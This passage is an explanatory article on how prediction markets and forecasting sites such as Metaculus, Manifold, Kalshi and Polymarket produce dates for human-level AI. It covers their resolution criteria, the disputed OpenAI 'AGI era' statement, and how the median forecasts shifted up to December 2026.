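# Prediction-market forecasts of when AI reaches human-level capability, and how to read their confidence intervals

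## What prediction markets are and how they come to give a date for human-level AI

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as an election win, an interest rate cut or a sports result. Observers read a contract's price as the probability of the event. A forecasting platform instead collects probability forecasts from its members, without trading, and scores them once the outcome is known. Journalists and researchers often call both "markets". Both host questions about when artificial intelligence will match human abilities, and people usually report the answers as a single year, such as 2031, sometimes with a range of years around it.

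Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though the exact definition varies between forecasting questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because this term is defined by effects rather than abilities, a forecaster can expect transformative AI a decade after AGI without contradiction.

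### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some company builds AGI before 2030 and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 25 cents. Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges, explains in its guide *How to read probabilities* that the buyer of a "Yes" contract at that price risks 25 cents to win 75. Another trader takes the other side by paying 75 cents for a "No" contract, which pays $1 if no company builds AGI before the deadline. Together the two traders have put in $1, and one of them will collect all of it. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* describes the same matching between a 60-cent Yes buyer and a 40-cent No buyer.

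Whether 25 cents is a good price depends on what the buyer believes. Someone who puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at 35% values a Yes contract at 35 cents, so they expect to gain 10 cents per contract before fees. Someone who puts it at 15% expects to lose 10 cents by buying Yes, but to gain 10 cents by buying No for 75 cents, because they value the No contract at 85 cents. In general, a buyer who estimates the probability at *p* and pays *q* expects to gain *p* − *q*. Buying Yes pushes the price up and buying No pushes it down, until the money on the two sides balances. The 25% probability implied by a 25-cent price is therefore a balance point among traders who disagree, and possibly none of them holds that exact view.

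The percentage a site displays may not be a price at which anyone can currently trade. The bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept. *Prices orderbook*, a help page from Kalshi's main rival, Polymarket, gives an example with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40. The site displays the midpoint, 37%, although a buyer would have to pay 40 cents and a seller would receive only 34. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, however old it is. This matters little in a busy election contract, but few people trade some of the contracts on distant AI milestones, so a displayed "12%" can stand for a rather wide range of prices.

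### Why people expect prices to pool information

Asterisk magazine (2026) traces the case for prediction markets to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered local knowledge better than any central planner could. In 2007, a group of scholars including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman published a statement supporting prediction markets as an aid to public and private decisions.

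A person who knows something that the price does not yet reflect can trade on it for a profit, the *p* − *q* of the trade above, and the trade moves the price towards what that person knows. Nobody has to decide beforehand who the experts are. People who trade on bad information lose money to people with better information, so they have a reason to stop trading or to learn more first.

Hayek's argument applies to a price on AGI only to the extent that people who know something about AI have bet on it. Asterisk found that roughly 90% of the trading volume on Kalshi comes from sports betting. It counted dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million in volume, on questions such as which laboratory will have the top model on a given date.

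### Three markets: Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold

Kalshi is a federally supervised US exchange where people trade with real dollars. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives trading, designated it a contract market in November 2020 (CFTC, 2020). That supervision is in dispute, and by June 2026 the CFTC had sued nine states to stop them from regulating Kalshi and Polymarket themselves, according to CBS News' *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?* (2026).

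Polymarket also runs on real money, in cryptocurrency. Traders put up a digital dollar called pUSD, and each $1 of it creates one Yes share and one No share, which Polymarket records on a public blockchain. In many of its markets, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, others have a limited time to challenge it, and an outside system called UMA settles any dispute. This procedure matters more for "AGI" than for an election, because reasonable people could disagree about whether an AI system qualifies.

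Polymarket runs two exchanges, one international and one in the United States, so a quoted "Polymarket price" is incomplete unless it names the exchange. Sweet (2026), in *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, reports for the Associated Press that the company moved offshore in 2022 after it settled federal charges of running an unregistered derivatives market. It later bought a licensed exchange and reopened in the United States at the end of 2025. Its executives say they keep the US business separate from the international one.

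Manifold uses play money called mana, which it will not convert into cash, and gives every new user 1,000 units. Anyone can create a market on any question. The creator decides the market's outcome, though moderators overturn that decision in exceptional cases. Traders don't have to wait for a counterparty, because a program called an automated market maker trades with them at a price that moves with each purchase. As a result, Manifold has prices for many AI questions that no real-money exchange lists, and a single large bet can shift the probability in a small market.

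Manifold argues that its play-money prices deserve to be taken seriously because its users compete for prestige. It also publishes a running comparison of its probabilities with outcomes. It is hard to establish whether real-money markets do better. Asterisk wanted to compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus but couldn't, because too few questions appeared on both the exchanges and those two sites.

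### Metaculus: scored forecasts without trading

The AGI date most often quoted as a "market" forecast comes from Metaculus, a site that combines probabilities submitted by its members. Members don't buy or sell anything, and according to its FAQ, Metaculus has some similarities to a prediction market "but ultimately is not one". Some research reports also use the term loosely. Sarma and colleagues group crowd forecasting and prediction markets under one heading, and cite the Metaculus criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI when they describe how far expected dates have moved forward.

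Metaculus rewards forecasters with a score instead of trading profits, but an obvious scoring rule can reward dishonesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will show a six, to which an honest forecaster answers 17%. If the score were the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the honest answer would average 0.72 and an answer of 5% would average 0.80, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating. Metaculus instead uses the natural logarithm of that probability. The honest answer then averages −0.45 and the 5% answer averages −0.54 (higher is better), because the exaggerator loses heavily when a six does come up. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when, as here, people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

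For a question about a date, the forecaster draws a probability curve over possible dates, and the score depends on the curve's height at the date the event occurs. A narrow spike on 2030 scores very well if AGI arrives in 2030 and badly if it arrives in 2036. A low, broad curve earns a modest score across many years. This rule is also proper, so forecasters gain nothing on average by overstating or understating their certainty. Its weakness for AGI is that members learn their score only when the question resolves, which may be many years away.

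Metaculus combines many forecasts into one public figure by taking their median, the middle value, and giving recent forecasts more weight. In the FAQ's example, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, and the site shows 60%. It would still show 60% if the lowest forecast dropped to 1%, whereas on an exchange the same person could move the price a long way by betting enough money. The median therefore limits the effect of any one extreme forecast, but it ignores how much anybody would stake on being right. Metaculus combines forecasts on the reasoning that individual errors tend to cancel out, which the FAQ says requires that the group as a whole not be biased in one direction. A member who spots a shared bias can earn a better score by departing from it, and a cash prize in the site's tournaments, but that one forecast hardly moves the median, while a trader on an exchange moves the price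 by betting against the bias.

### From probabilities to a date

We need a few statistical terms to get from these probabilities to a year. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI can arrive in one of only six possible years, with the following made-up probabilities.

| Year of arrival | Chance of that year | Cumulative probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 15% | 25% |
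| 2031 | 25% | 50% |
| 2035 | 25% | 75% |
| 2045 | 15% | 90% |
| 2080 | 10% | 100% |

The cumulative probability is the chance that AGI has arrived by a given date, found by adding up the middle column to that date. It reaches 50% at the median date, here 2031, so the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as afterwards. Similarly, it reaches 25% at the 25th percentile, 2029, and 75% at the 75th percentile, 2035. The 50% interval runs between those two dates. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, 2028, to the 90th, 2045.

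The mean date is the average of all the possible years, each weighted by its probability. In the table it is about 2038, seven years after the median, mostly because of the bottom row. If the forecaster moved that last 10% from 2080 to 2180, the mean would rise by ten years to 2048. If the forecaster gave the 10% to "never", the mean would be undefined. The median would stay at 2031 in both cases. Forecasts of AGI nearly always have a long tail of late dates, so the median is more useful than the mean, and it is the one Metaculus marks on its charts.

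On Metaculus the date comes from curves that members draw. Each member can combine up to five bell-shaped components and set the weight of each. For instance, a member might use a tall one around 2030 for the case where present methods suffice and a flat one stretching to 2060 for the case where they do not. The site can display the result as a cumulative probability, and it draws vertical lines at the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. Where a question has an open upper bound, members can also place some probability beyond the last date on the chart. For example, a question on when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as later than 29 March 2022, the end of its range, because no launch had taken place by then.

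On an exchange, traders buy and sell yes-or-no contracts instead of drawing a curve, so getting a date requires a contract series, meaning several contracts on the same event with successive deadlines. If the traders all shared the beliefs in the table, a contract on AGI before 2030 would trade near 25 cents, one on AGI before 2032 near 50 cents, and one on AGI before 2036 near 75 cents. These prices match the right-hand column of the table. The difference between the first two prices is the chance that AGI arrives in 2030 or 2031, and the median is the date at which the price crosses 50 cents. In practice, exchanges list few deadlines, and these seldom fall exactly on the median, so readers have to estimate it from the prices on either side. If even the contract with the latest deadline trades below 50 cents, the series shows only that the median is after that deadline.

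Prediction markets can provide different kinds of evidence about when AGI will arrive, as shown by prices that The Information, a technology news site, compared in about December 2025. Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during the following year. Traders on Manifold thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, which makes 2036 their median date. The Kalshi and Polymarket prices give only the probability that one company will announce AGI by one deadline. Deriving a date for AGI from them would also require prices for later deadlines and some view of how an announcement by OpenAI relates to the arrival of AGI.

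## Checking which event a forecast is about

Every forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when it counts as settled. A forecast date is for whatever satisfies those rules, which can be very different from what a reader understands by AGI. One well-known question requires a two-hour conversation and the assembly of a model car, among other things. Another depends on whether OpenAI makes an announcement. Anyone quoting an AGI date, or comparing two of them, first needs to check what the rules require.

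### The Metaculus general-AI question

The Metaculus date that people quote for AGI usually comes from the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. About 1,900 people had forecast on it by early December 2026, when it was still open with an estimate of April 2030. Manifold traders bet on a copy with the same title, which reproduces the criteria in full. The criteria require a single AI system to meet four conditions.

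| Condition | What the system has to do | Probable state in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio | Unmet; the best-known success came in a five-minute test |
| Robotics | Put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | Unmet as far as is publicly known |
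| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on the MMLU benchmark, with at least 75% in every subject | Almost certainly within reach of the leading models |
| Coding | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but hard to confirm |

In a Turing test, human judges exchange messages with people and with a machine and try to tell which is which. The test is adversarial if the judges ask difficult questions chosen to favour the human participants and do their best to expose the machine. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and APPS is a collection of programming problems.

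GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged 88.7% on MMLU, and models have improved a great deal since. However, a system that scores 74% in even one subject fails the condition, whatever its average. Coding is harder to check because developers have moved on from APPS to other tests, and few published APPS scores exist for recent models. GPT-4 solved about 22% of the APPS problems. The benchmark may also contain faulty problems. If more than a tenth of the interview-level ones had errors in their answer checks, even a perfect programmer would miss the 90% threshold.

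One system has to meet all four conditions, so the date depends on the slowest one. Suppose a forecaster gives each condition an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The true figure would be higher because progress in one area tends to come with progress in others, but it can't exceed the chance of the least likely condition. A forecaster could expect AI to handle nearly any desk job by 2028 and still answer 2033 here because the model car condition could take until then.

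The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a knowledge question or report its progress while it builds the car. This rules out a bundle of specialised programs that each handle one task.

The question resolves as soon as someone demonstrates such a system, its developers confidently and credibly state that it meets the criteria, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does. Nobody is required to run the tests. A developer's statement would have to cover these specific criteria, including the one about the model car. OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he believed the company had reached AGI, but he did not claim that a system had met these criteria, and Metaculus still had the question open three months later.

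The answer is the date when the system and its abilities first became public, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. If a committee decided in 2028 that a model described in 2026 had qualified, the answer would be 2026. So the question being open doesn't quite prove that no qualifying system exists.

Some forecasters doubt that a system that meets Metaculus' criteria for strong AGI will deserve to be called AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the market's creator finding it absurd to call the qualifying system AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether the system has fundamental limitations that would prevent it from doing other things, such as running a company or developing new medicines. The market seems to have attracted only seven traders, so the 76% is weak evidence. The objection is still reasonable, since a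 system could pass four fixed tests and be unable to learn an unfamiliar job. The opposite error is at least as likely, because a system could do all the intellectual work that people do but fail the tests because it lacks good robot hands.

### The Metaculus weak-AI question

Metaculus has an easier question on the first "weakly general" AI system, which again requires one unified system to do everything. The system has to

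- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

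Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, said in a post that three of the four requirements had been met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the video game.

That tally combines three different models, while the question requires one. This is probably a minor problem for the Winograd challenge and the SAT, because newer models can generally do what older ones did. The Turing test is more doubtful, because nobody awards the medal that sets the standard, and the Loebner contest last took place in 2019. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was still open for forecasts in September 2021, but Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous a month later. Somebody at Metaculus will have to judge whether a different test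 is close enough.

The last obstacle is an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player collects keys and avoids traps across many rooms but rarely scores points, so a learning program gets little feedback. AI companies also have almost no commercial reason to train a general model on the game, so the condition could stay unmet for a long time because nobody tries. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a much stricter limit of 30 minutes, was also still open in November 2025.

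Metaculus's general-AI question doesn't include the game, so a system could meet the "general" criteria before any system meets the "weak" ones, despite the names.

One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. That market started from the Metaculus question but had a looser rule, under which industry experts would have to agree that someone had achieved weak AGI. Another commenter refused to bet under that rule because they considered "industry experts" biased. So even a market that links to a Metaculus question may settle on different grounds.

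### Turing-test markets and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Manifold's *AGI When?* market sets the date on a large clock on the site's AI page. It resolves to the year when an AI system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. The criteria don't include robotics or benchmark scores, so "AGI" in the title means the ability to pass a conversational test. The creator labelled the criteria a draft and referred traders to a Metaculus question on a long Turing test and a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor as models for the test.

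Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet in 2002 that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil, an inventor known for his predictions about technology, took the other side. They each staked $10,000 through Long Bets, a site for public wagers, with the winnings to go to charity. Judges interview the computer and several human "foils" by text, and the computer and the foils try to convince the judges that they are human. Under the detailed terms, there are three judges, each interview lasts two hours, and the computer has to fool at least two judges.

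One Manifold trader believed Long Bets is committed to organising a test in 2029. Another knew of no planned test, and a third asked how we can know that current AI wouldn't already pass. Under the market's wording, a system only has to be capable of passing, but without a test there is no agreed way to show that it is.

The closest thing to a result is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5, which was instructed to act like a person, 73% of the time. A trader on Manifold called this strong evidence that AI could pass the full test already or very soon. Another, who had tried the experiment online, pointed to a weakness in the judges. Random guessing would have picked the AI only 50% of the time, so the judges did worse than chance, and skilled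 adversaries would presumably have done better. The full test also gives those adversaries hours instead of minutes, so a program has far more chances to make a mistake.

The traders' more basic worry is that nobody is building an AI to pass the test. Developers generally train their models to be honest and to acknowledge that they are AI. To pass, a model would have to invent a life story, make human mistakes, and hide its superhuman knowledge and typing speed for hours. One trader argued that no developer will ever train a model to lie to that extent, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet. The GPT-4.5 result weakens this argument somewhat, because the model needed only a prompt, not special training, to maintain a convincing persona for five minutes. It is unclear whether a prompt would be enough against expert judges over two hours.

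An AI might fail the test in 2029 only because it is obviously cleverer than the humans beside it. Someone had suggested that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet by claiming victory in that case. The same trader disagreed, arguing that Kapor had written specifically about how hard it is to imitate a human precisely. On this view, the test is deliberately unfair to the machine so that passing leaves no room for doubt. An AI could therefore match people at most intellectual work for years without passing, and the market's date could fall well after the arrival of what most people mean by AGI.

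The bet could also end without a test if Kurzweil concedes because no suitable AI exists, or Kapor concedes because AI has plainly become clever enough. Whoever resolves the markets that depend on the bet would then have to decide how to treat the concession. Traders also treat the final option in *AGI When?*, 2049, as "2049 or later", so bets on it include bets that no AI will pass for many decades. Metaculus has its own version of the event, a question on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which it listed as open in October 2025 with 175 forecasters.

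Other markets don't use tests. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* belongs to a series that defines AGI as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. The market would resolve to Yes if someone created and publicly announced such a system before the deadline. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of AGI than assembling a model car or passing an imitation game, but no score or demonstration settles whether a system meets it. Traders therefore have to predict the judgement of whoever resolves the market as well as the progress of AI.

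### Contracts that pay on an announcement

The real-money exchanges avoid testing for AGI by asking whether a company will announce it. Kalshi's series on OpenAI is titled "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", but a contract pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by its deadline, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of the listing from April 2026 on a cryptocurrency wallet's site, shows deadlines before 2027, 2028 and 2030.

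The difference between "achieve" and "announces" affects who gets paid. Holders of Yes contracts lose if OpenAI builds AGI and keeps quiet, but win if OpenAI announces AGI, even if most researchers disagree. If Google builds AGI first, the contract is unaffected. The rule also doesn't define AGI, so OpenAI can use whichever definition it likes.

The price therefore depends partly on OpenAI's reasons to make or avoid an announcement. For years the main reason was commercial, because under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would have affected Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. The two companies had reportedly tied the term to $100 billion in profits. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, two traders made arguments that were not about how capable the models were. One cited the $100 billion figure as a reason to expect no declaration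 for a few years, and the other replied that OpenAI only had to make the claim for the market to resolve YES.

Polymarket's contract has broader wording and a deadline of 31 December 2026. According to the rules reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, the contract pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces that it has created AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the primary source, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used".

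ClearMarket, which grades the clarity of market rules, gave these rules a C in June 2026, partly because they name several sources but include no way to break a tie between them. *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page on the tracking site Orrery, had rated the same contract "low risk" in May and found no obvious warning signs. It noted that if the published source is ambiguous, holders of the UMA token decide the outcome through the outside system Polymarket uses for disputes. Three months after ClearMarket's grade, OpenAI produced the kind of case the rules had left open.

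### OpenAI's "AGI era" statement and whether the contracts paid

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios). He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

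A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He had earlier called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term for OpenAI, which could now use it freely because the AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement was gone.

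The wording of a contract decides what such a statement is worth, as a comparison of three rules shows.

| Market | What has to happen | Does Brockman's statement count? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Probably not |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | Arguable |
| Manifold's market for 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive, with Brockman given as an example, claims to have achieved AGI | Very probably, if he had said it in 2025 |

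Brockman spoke for himself and passed up an opportunity to make a formal declaration on OpenAI's behalf. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company "isn't officially calling" the model AGI. Kalshi's contract takes its outcome from OpenAI, so it seems to require more than Brockman's personal statement.

A Yes holder on Polymarket has a better case. A company president speaking to reporters at a product launch is an official representative on any normal reading, and this one said he thought "we're there". The No side can answer that he gave a personal opinion and invited disagreement, which is not the same as announcing that the company has created anything.

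The rule relies on credible reporting, but that doesn't settle the matter because the reports disagreed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, presented the remark as a claim that Astra qualifies as AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, went further and attributed to OpenAI the view that Astra likely marks the start of AGI. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) also attributed the "AGI era" line to OpenAI, but the article attributed it to Brockman. The reports also differed on how OpenAI defines AGI. Franzen quoted the company's charter, which says "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Constantin gave the definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

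It is unclear whether either exchange has paid out on the statement. Based on the wording alone, a payout would be surprising from Kalshi but not from Polymarket. If neither exchange accepted the briefing as an announcement, a plainer statement from OpenAI could still settle their 2026 contracts, which run until the end of December. The same remark could also lead to a payout on one exchange but not the other, so a gap between Kalshi and Polymarket prices after 3 September might come from the word "representative" and the dispute procedure, even if traders on both exchanges agree about AI.

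### Why none of these dates is a date for transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" refers to effects on the economy and society, but none of the rules above mentions output, employment, scientific progress or any other effect. A laboratory could demonstrate a system that meets all the Metaculus conditions without immediately changing the economy. The effects would depend on what the system costs to run, how reliable it is, and how quickly firms and governments reorganise around it. Conversely, AI that automated most scientific research could transform the economy even if it never passed for human or assembled a model car.

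Writers often treat a forecast of one event as a forecast of another. PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (February 2026) reported that Kalshi traders gave a 42% probability that OpenAI would "achieve AGI" before 2030, and took this as a sign that opinion was settling on "a late-decade arrival for transformative AI". But the contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, which is a different event from achieving it or from AI transforming the economy. The figure doesn't support a late-decade date even for the announcement, because a 42% probability means traders thought OpenAI was more likely than not to make no such announcement before 2030.

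Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. To get from an announcement price to the probability that AGI exists by the same deadline, a reader needs two further estimates:

P(AGI) = P(announcement) × P(AGI, given an announcement) + P(no announcement) × P(AGI, given no announcement)

Two hypothetical readers could both accept the market's 42% and still disagree widely about whether AGI will exist before 2030. One thinks companies exaggerate, and gives a 30% chance that AGI exists if OpenAI announces it and 10% if it doesn't. This reader's probability of AGI before 2030 is 0.42 × 0.30 + 0.58 × 0.10, or about 18%. The other trusts OpenAI's judgement and expects rival companies to succeed too, and gives 90% and 50%. This reader's probability is 0.42 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 0.50, or about 67%. Estimating the probability of transformative AI would require a further step, from the existence of AGI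 to its effects, and that step is at least as uncertain.

Agreement between dates can also mislead. A commenter on Manifold observed that the Manifold and Metaculus forecasts for AGI had converged on 2030, but that their definitions differed. One date was for a Turing test, and the other was for a Turing test plus robotics, knowledge and coding. Forecasters with the same beliefs would normally give a later date for the longer list, so if the dates match, the two groups probably disagree about something, such as how strict the judges in a Turing test will be.

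A question about transformative AI needs a measurable trigger, such as a year of very fast growth in world output. Metaculus has hosted one question of roughly this kind, on whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth at either speed would be far outside modern experience, so the question does concern transformative change. But it is about the order of two events, so a forecaster can answer it confidently without having a view on the decade in which they will happen.

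## The dates forecasters gave by late 2026 and how they have moved

On 6 December 2026, the forecast for the general-AI question on Metaculus was 15 April 2030, with predictions from about 1,900 people. Less than six months earlier, it was February 2033. A forecast AGI date is therefore of little use without the day it was recorded, and many of the dates in circulation are a year or two old.

### The newest readings

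The intervals in the table below come from the list of AI questions that Metaculus displayed sometime between late July and late October 2026. The Kalshi prices come from Solflare's copy of the exchange's listing.

| Event | Read on | Central date or price | 50% interval | Forecasters or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | Not displayed | About 1,900 people |
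| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Late July to late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 people |
| First weakly general AI system (Metaculus) | Late July to late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | About 1,800 people |
| AI able to pass a high-quality Turing test (Manifold) | 9 May 2026 | 2046 (an average) | None | About 1,100 traders; 1.1 million mana traded |
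| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi, from Solflare) | 3 April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | None | Real money; amount not listed |
| OpenAI announces AGI during 2026 (Kalshi and Polymarket, from The Information) | About December 2025 | 11% to 15% | None | Real money; amount not listed |

The newest median for general AI has no interval. Since Metaculus displayed the interval in the second row, the median has moved almost seven months earlier, and the ends of the interval have probably moved too. Anyone quoting a date with a range should take both from the second row and mention the newer median separately.

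Manifold's 2046 is by far the latest date in the table, and it deserves the least weight because it is a mean, not a median. Two copies of the page stored on 7 March 2026 showed 2036 and 2038, and by 9 May the date had reached 2046. The Metaculus date moved by less than two years that spring, so it is hard to believe that Manifold's traders had collectively come to expect human-level AI a decade later. A few large bets on the last answer seem a more likely cause.

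The Information reported a 2036 median for Manifold traders, which may have come from the same headline. If the reporter took 2036 from the top of this page, it was a mean, and the traders' median was probably earlier.

The exchange prices all predate Brockman's "AGI era" remark of 3 September 2026, so they are a poor guide to December prices. They had been fairly steady earlier in the year, with Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2030 at 42% in February and 44% in April.

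The same Metaculus list includes questions about what happens after AGI, which drew fewer forecasters. On one, 357 forecasters expected 28 months to pass between the first weakly general system and the first superintelligent one, with a 50% interval from 8 to 117 months. On another, 35 forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with an interval from 3.4% to 11.6%. That would be very fast by modern standards, but an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, so this small group did not expect AGI to transform the economy on that scale within five years.

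### Where "around 2031" comes from

The 2031 figure has two separate origins. One is the Metaculus question on general AI, where forecasters in December 2024 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Wiblin (2026), in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gives the median at the start of 2025 as July 2031.

The other is Manifold's Turing-test market, whose headline on 8 April 2025 was "2,031 expected". That matched the Metaculus year, but the two forecasts were for different events and used different statistics. One trader explained that Manifold was displaying a weighted average. Another pointed out, while the headline still read 2031, that the answers from 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median at 2029 or earlier. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison from early 2025, likewise found that Manifold gave about an even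 chance of AGI before 2028. Measured by medians, Manifold traders expected their event two or three years before Metaculus forecasters expected theirs.

The Metaculus figure was also out of date by the time Manifold's headline showed 2031. On 22 February 2025, the Metaculus median was already 4 April 2030.

The 2031 figure is out of date. The Metaculus median in December 2026 is about a year earlier, and Manifold's last headline figure is 15 years later. The Metaculus median probably passed through 2031 again in the summer or autumn of 2026, as it moved from February 2033 to November 2030, so an article from those months could have quoted the figure correctly. 2031 is also well inside the latest 50% interval, so it is still acceptable as a rough idea of what Metaculus forecasters expect, but it should not be given as the December 2026 median.

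### The general-AI question since 2020

Metaculus opened the general-AI question on 23 August 2020. These are its medians on the dates for which a reading exists.

| Read on | Median | 50% interval | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About fifty years away | | |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | | |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 10 October 2026 to 18 April 2038 | 1,499 |
| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 | | About 1,800 |
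| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 13 October 2028 to June 2045 | About 1,800 |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2032 | | |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 20 March 2029 to June 2041 | About 1,900 |
| Late July to late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |
| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | | About 1,900 |

Between 2020 and the end of 2024, the median forecast moved from roughly 2070 to 2031. All later moves have been much smaller, but they get more attention because they change the date by a large fraction of the time remaining.

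The median forecast on Metaculus moved later during 2025, reaching October 2033 by 13 October, three and a half years later than it had been in February. Wiblin describes the change over the year as an extension of two and a half years, from July 2031 to November 2033. That comparison starts before the dip of February 2025, so it understates the rise from February's low, which was more than three and a half years.

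Some of the movement looks like noise. Between 13 and 30 October 2025 the median date moved earlier by four months, and by late January it had moved later by five. The change from mid-2032 in April 2026 to February 2033 on the Metaculus list of 20 June may also be noise. A move of a few months in either direction is probably not worth explaining.

The median moved much more after June 2026. It came forward by more than two years in at most four months, then by almost seven months more before 6 December, which brought it within eleven days of the February 2025 median. Forecasters in December 2026 thought general AI was a little over three years away, compared with about five years in February 2025.

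Between Metaculus's reading of 30 October 2025 and the latest one, the upper end of the interval moved more than eight years earlier, from June 2045 to October 2036, while the lower end moved less than seven months earlier. The group had come to think a long delay was much less likely, but general AI by early 2028 only slightly more likely.

### The weak-AI question, and how people confuse the two

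The easier Metaculus question, on the first weakly general system, has a longer history, and its forecasts have moved differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) recorded a date of 2036, with a 50% interval from 2029 to 2059. At that time, forecasters gave a 10% chance that it would happen within a few years and a 10% chance that it would take more than a century. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that by July 2023 the date was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the prediction of early 2020. The first forecasts must therefore have been for around 2051.

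January 2026 passed with the question still open. The Metaculus median had already been moving later, from 16 April 2027 on 5 September 2025 to 17 October 2027 by the end of October 2025. It reached 23 June 2028 on 20 June 2026, then came forward to 3 September 2027 in the reading from late July to late October 2026. That is about 20 months later than the date forecasters gave in mid-2023. The common claim that AGI forecasts keep getting earlier is therefore true of this question between 2020 and 2023, but not since.

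Both articles described the weak-AI question in terms that suggest a more capable AI. Astral Codex Ten called the event the "first AGI", and The Decoder's headline called it "human-like AI". Their dates, 2036 and then 2026, are for the weak-AI question, while the 2031 date from December 2024 is for the general-AI question. A reader who treated all three as one series might wrongly conclude that forecasters lost confidence in AI during 2024.

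### Why the dates moved later in 2025

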